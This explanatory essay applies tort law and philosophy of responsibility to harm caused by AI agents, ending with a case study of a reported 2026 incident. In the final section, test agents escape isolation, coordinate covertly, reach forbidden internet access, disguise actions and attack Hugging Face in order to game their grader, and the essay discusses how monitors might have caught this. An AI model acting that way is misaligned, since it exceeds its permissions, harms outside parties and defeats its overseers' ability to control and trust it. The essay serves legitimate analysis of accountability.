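- **Legal cause:** the harm was among the risks that made the conduct careless.
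- **Harm:** the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Duty matters most for omissions. *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI, restates California's rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But courts rarely require a stranger to step in, so the claim against C would probably fail if C was only a visitor.

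The breach determines which alternative the investigator should test, because the right comparison is with what a careful agent would have done, which may be the same harmful action. Suppose that only A's valve was open, and that A opened it without reading the level gauge, although the procedures required A to read it. If the gauge worked, reading it would have shown A that the tank was full, and A would have kept the valve shut. If the gauge was stuck at "low", A would still have opened the valve after reading it. In the second case, A's opening the valve caused the flood but A's carelessness did not, so a claim based on the unread gauge fails.

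Du and Chen organize Audita's findings under duty, breach, causation and harm, so the findings can include a breach that did not affect the outcome. They have no separate heading for legal cause, and they intend the findings as an input to legal judgment.

Legal cause excludes harms that a careless act produced only by coincidence. Suppose B switches off the level alarm, and a technician hurrying to switch it back on slips on the stairs and breaks her wrist. She would not have fallen if B had left the alarm alone. But the plant keeps the alarm on to prevent floods rather than falls, so a court would probably not hold B liable for her injury. Like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, this judgment depends on what the agent should have expected, but the court has to answer yes or no.

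### Several wrongdoers and one loss

American courts make an exception to the but-for test for cases like version 1. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, the Restatement (Third) of Torts counts both as factual causes. A and B therefore cannot escape liability by each arguing that the other's act would have been enough to cause the harm.

In version 2, a court would probably find that A caused the flood, since B's valve stayed shut. A could still argue for lower damages because the basement was about to flood anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a live wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the electric company had taken only moments of life from him, too little to be worth damages. A's argument is weaker if B would also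 have been negligent in opening its valve, because the neighbor might then recover nothing from either firm.

When a court finds more than one party liable, the rule for collecting the money can matter more than the shares. Suppose a jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to A, 20 percent to B and 60 percent to C, and C is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the neighbor can collect the full $60,000 from A, who can recover some of it from B but none from C. If liability is only several, A and B owe $12,000 each and the neighbor loses $36,000. Since 1986, California has applied joint and several liability to economic losses such as repairs, and several liability to non-economic losses such as pain.

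Courts have also dealt with cases in which only one defendant caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show that either hunter was more likely than the other to have fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. The result resembles the one for version 1, but here one of the hunters did not cause the injury.

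In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court faced about 200 possible defendants. Pregnant women had taken DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula, and some of their daughters developed cancer years later. The daughters could not identify the maker of the pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each company liable in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 20 percent of the market would pay 20 percent of each daughter's damages. It would pay too much in most cases and too little in the rest, but its total payments would roughly match the harm it had caused. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further and held companies liable even if they could prove that they had not made the pills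 a particular mother took.

Market-share liability replaces actual causation in a single case with a statistic about many cases. This substitution is easier to defend for identical pills than for AI agents, whose risks can depend on their instructions, tools and permissions. Two operators with equal shares of an "agent market" may have created very different risks.

### Moral responsibility for a contribution

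Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2012), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, propose three conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome:

- **Agency:** the person can form intentions, plan, and distinguish right from wrong.
- **Causal relevance:** the person's action contributed to the outcome, which Braham and van Hees test with a version of NESS.
- **Opportunity to avoid:** the person had a reasonable alternative.

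An agent's knowledge affects whether the alternative was reasonable. If A had every reason to think the tank was empty, A had no reason to keep the valve shut, even though A could have done so.

The alternative only has to let the agent avoid *contributing*. On accounts based on the power to prevent harm, A is not individually responsible in version 1, but Braham and van Hees can hold A responsible because A could have kept its own valve shut. This seems the better moral judgment of someone who knowingly helps cause a flood that others would have caused anyway.

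But if A is a program, it may not meet the agency condition. The person who installed it may not have known what it would do, and the person who approved the installation may never have seen it run.

### Many hands, gaps and voids

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a version of this difficulty in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson thought individuals could remain responsible for their own contributions, depending on what they caused and what they knew or intended. He rejected the two convenient answers of blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organization.

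Sometimes an outcome has causes, but no one is morally responsible for it. Braham and van Hees (2011) call such a case a responsibility void. Suppose a tank overflows only if both valves are open, and A and B each consult a register that wrongly lists the other's valve as shut. Both open their valves and contribute to the flood, but neither had a good reason to hold back. If nobody was at fault for the error in the register either, no one is morally responsible for the flood.

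Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines make it common for nobody to be responsible for what a machine does. On his account, people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine changes its behavior through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.

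Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for what it does, because they are in command of it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Himmelreich's argument seems more useful for AI agents. A company may be unable to predict what an agent will do next, but it can still decide whether to run it, for how long, and under what supervision. The company can therefore be responsible for harm it did not specifically foresee, just as someone who lets a bull loose in a market is responsible for the injuries without knowing whom it will hit.

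The reply works only if the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. If an agent does something that no reasonable person would have expected, the moral gap may be real. The law can still compensate the victim through strict liability, which does not require fault. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) offers another way to fill the gap by arguing that an organized group such as a company can itself be fit to be held responsible, even if no member is fully to blame.

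### From an agent to someone who can pay

Nian and colleagues note that the chain from user to agent to tool can also include a skill (a packaged set of instructions or tools) and an outside service, and they propose measuring the fraction of an agent's actions for which the log records the whole chain. A complete chain shows only who took part, and the law must still determine which of them is accountable.

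Courts do not treat the agent itself as a party that can be held liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

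California has barred a similar argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

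The section therefore covers developers, deployers and users, but a claimant still has to prove every element of negligence. Instead of arguing that the agent acted by itself, defendants will presumably argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which is permitted.

The European Union has done more to help claimants prove causation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must bring their laws into line by December 9, 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it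 on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

Three sets of presumptions lighten the claimant's burden:

- **Defect.** A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Causal link.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
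- **Excessive difficulty.** The court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them too hard to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The directive's justification, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers know more about their products than injured people do. Manufacturers may rebut any of the presumptions.

Suppose a homeowner buys an AI controller that opens a valve although her tank is full. Once she establishes the defect, a court presumes that it caused the flood. The manufacturer might reply that another company's controller was ready to open a second valve, as in version 2. The directive does not define a causal link, so the reply's success could depend on whether the national court applies a strict but-for test. If both controllers were defective and opened their valves, as in version 1, the homeowner could hold the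 two manufacturers jointly and severally liable.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. A business that only deploys an AI system is generally not its manufacturer, so a claimant suing it has to rely on national rules about fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with such claims by presuming, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

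Claimants also need records. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, although Du and Chen describe the logging duty as already in force. Until the duties apply, a European claimant may have a presumption against a manufacturer who withholds logs, but the AI Act does not guarantee that the manufacturer kept any.

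### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' transcripts, and METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

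Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They wanted to trick the program that would score them, and most appear to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how that program worked. They believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances, or running copies, of one internal research model. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

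#### One instance or one model

The agent that set up the main message board was probably a less important cause than it first seems. If it had done nothing, another board would probably have served instead, since other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier and agents had used improvised boards since May. This agent's action resembles A's opening in version 2, but with many backups instead of one.

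An ordinary participant mattered even less. Suppose, for illustration, that any 100 participants would have been enough for the attack to succeed. With 700 taking part, 601 would have had to hold back to prevent it, so each instance has a degree of responsibility of 1/601. The degrees change if each model counts as one agent, with 665 participants from the research model and 35 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the research model leaves 35 participants, too few for the attack to succeed, so the research model's degree of responsibility is 1. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol leaves 665, which is still enough, so its degree is 0.

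The table also shows the results for the case where 30 participants would have been enough. The Shapley shares use the same coalition value as for the tank.

| | 100 participants needed | 30 participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility of each instance | 1/601 | 1/671 |
| Degree of the research model, counted as one agent | 1 | 1/2 |
| Degree of GPT-5.6 Sol, counted as one agent | 0 | 1/2 |
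| Shapley share of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 instances together | 5% | 5% |
| Shapley share of GPT-5.6 Sol, counted as one agent | 0% | 50% |
| Degree and Shapley share of OpenAI, counted as one agent | 1 and 100% | 1 and 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's share can be 0, 5 or 50 percent, even though its instances do the same things in every case. An investigator could not simply use these figures, because some of the real participants coordinated others' work, which means they were not interchangeable. But anyone building a better model of the attack would still have to decide who counts as one agent.

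A good reason to count the model is that all 665 instances run on the same trained network. Retraining the network would change the behavior of every instance, while stopping one instance would leave the other 664 as they were. In a structural causal model, retraining corresponds to replacing a policy that many agents share, and stopping one instance corresponds to replacing one action.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that hesitated because the next step was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If the agents were two employees, we would probably hold the one who gave the order partly responsible for what the other did. But both were probably instances of the same model, which would make the exchange more like one person overcoming a doubt.

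But not every instance took part in the attack. OpenAI quotes some that refused because they considered it wrong. METR found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part, so a few dozen did not. An instance's instructions and the messages it had read evidently affected what it did.

It is also uncertain whether a different model would have prevented the attack. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in, and nobody can tell from the published figures whether that model was less inclined to join than the research model, because OpenAI withheld details of how many agents it launched. METR also could not run the research model again because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

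#### From the model to the company

OpenAI controlled several things that could have changed the outcome without a new model. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such evaluations. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of public ChatGPT. The agents in the incident ran without these protections. A finding that "the model" caused the attack would therefore omit the conditions in which OpenAI ran it.

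According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the research model was a prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was thus its developer, deployer and user, which makes the chain of responsibility unusually short. Reid and colleagues call this kind of arrangement singular governance, in which one organization governs every agent in a system and can intervene in all of it. The harm fell on other companies, but OpenAI could have stopped every agent.

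If California law applied, a negligence claim by Hugging Face might look like this:

- **Duty.** OpenAI had to take ordinary care. It was testing how well agents could exploit software, which is a strong reason to keep them contained.
- **Breach.** Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One internal team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May.
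- **Factual cause.** OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitor was running on these evaluations.
- **Legal cause.** An attack on an outside company seems to be among the risks that make containment necessary.
- **Harm.** The agents gained credentials and limited private data. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so this element could be harder to prove than it looks.

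The evidence on factual cause is weaker than it first appears because OpenAI used hindsight from its investigation to improve a monitor's ability to detect this kind of behavior. The right comparison is with a monitor that a careful company would have run in early July, which might have caught less. An alert would also have helped only if someone had responded in time.

The incident is a clear case of the problem of many hands within the company. The team that saw the warning signs in May was not in charge of the response when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July. The leaders who were in charge did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the evaluations. It may be hard to say which of these people is morally responsible, but a claimant could sue the company without naming any of them.

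Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap is weaker here than the strangeness of the attack suggests. Probably nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack. But OpenAI had evidence six weeks earlier that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, so the general kind of risk was foreseeable. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but that description would not be a defense under section 1714.46.

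OpenAI could still argue that others were at fault. The agents were attempting a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. But OpenAI chose to use these tasks and to let some agents work on them for days. It could also blame weaknesses in Hugging Face's security, although a flaw that nobody knew about does not necessarily show negligence.

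European law would offer Hugging Face little recourse. A company cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, and OpenAI had never put the research model on the market. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so its logging duties would probably not have applied even if they had not been postponed.

The evidence is also uneven. METR investigated what the agents did and why, but OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were outside the agreed scope. The independent evidence is therefore strongest about individual agents, which cannot be sued, while most of the evidence about what the company could have prevented comes from the company. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze over a thousand very long transcripts. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis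 was misleading. At least 96 of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, though all the cases METR found were small tests.

Suppose the same 700 instances had belonged to 700 customers, each of whom ran one agent for a legitimate purpose. Each customer could truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its agent. A court might treat the agents like merging fires and count each as a cause, but it would still have to decide whether each customer had been careless. Most of them probably would not have been. Hugging Face would do better to sue the developer, whose decisions affected all 700 agents. The developer could reply that it no longer controlled how customers used the model, which OpenAI could not argue in July.
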